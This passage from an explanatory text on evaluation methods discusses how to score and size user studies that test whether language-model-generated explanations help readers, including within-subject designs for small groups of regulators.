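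The groups scored almost equally well, averaging 20.5 out of 27 points with the templates and 20.8 with the language model. The published averages imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.2 to 1.8 points, so a modest benefit from the language model is still possible. People also found the language model significantly more helpful. The experiment used one task and included no experts. It also had no group without explanations, because an earlier study had found that explanations of this kind helped.

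Researchers have to choose the points carefully, because a cautious reader may do well without understanding anything. In the building, someone who always leaves both robots on earns 40 points at the valve, 40 at the floodgate and 0 at the drain, a total of 80. The best choices earn 70, 40 and 60, a total of 170, so a good explanation can raise the score a lot. If readers lost only 5 points for each robot left on, the cautious reader would earn 230 out of 270, and a good explanation would barely affect the score.

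The points also measure how serious an error is. At the valve and floodgate together, a reader who believes the reversed text would earn 10 points instead of 110. But the building is fictional, so for a system that runs real valves, the researchers should repeat the test with its actual operators, who must also attend to alarms and other work.

### When regulators are scarce

A researcher can find 150 tenants online within days, but a country may have only a few dozen people who regulate a given kind of machine. Suh and colleagues saw the effects of such shortages in their review. Some studies had only two or three experts, and many tested college students instead of the doctors or pilots who would use the system. Testing students can't show how a regulator would read a report, and a language model would be an even more doubtful substitute.

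It is best for each regulator to read both raw results and generated text. In the study of the building, each could read eight findings, four in each form, and answer one scored question about each finding. Half the regulators would get the forms swapped, so that every finding appears in both. The order of the findings would vary to balance out practice and fatigue.

This design compares each regulator with herself, so differences in ability between regulators no longer obscure the effect of the text. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.4, about 25 regulators are enough to detect a rise from 60% to 75%, compared with 300 for separate groups answering one question each. The calculation assumes that the text helps all regulators about equally and that reading one finding doesn't change how they read the next. This design should leave out the reversed text, because someone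 who has just learned that one text was false will distrust the others.

A sample of 25 regulators is too small for some comparisons. If a separate study of tenants estimated their gain equally precisely, the researchers could expect to detect a difference between the two groups' gains only if it were about 21 points or more. They should report the regulators' gain with its interval and avoid claiming that regulators benefit more or less than tenants unless the gap is very large.

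A test with even fewer regulators can still show how readers misunderstand a text. If 15% of all regulators would misread a sentence in the same way, a test with 20 of them has a 96% chance of including at least one who does. The researchers can ask her to explain her answer, and then they can rewrite the sentence. But 20 people are too few to measure accurately how common the misreading is. If 16 of the 20 answer correctly, the share of all regulators who would do so could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide a range to show that the text has passed.
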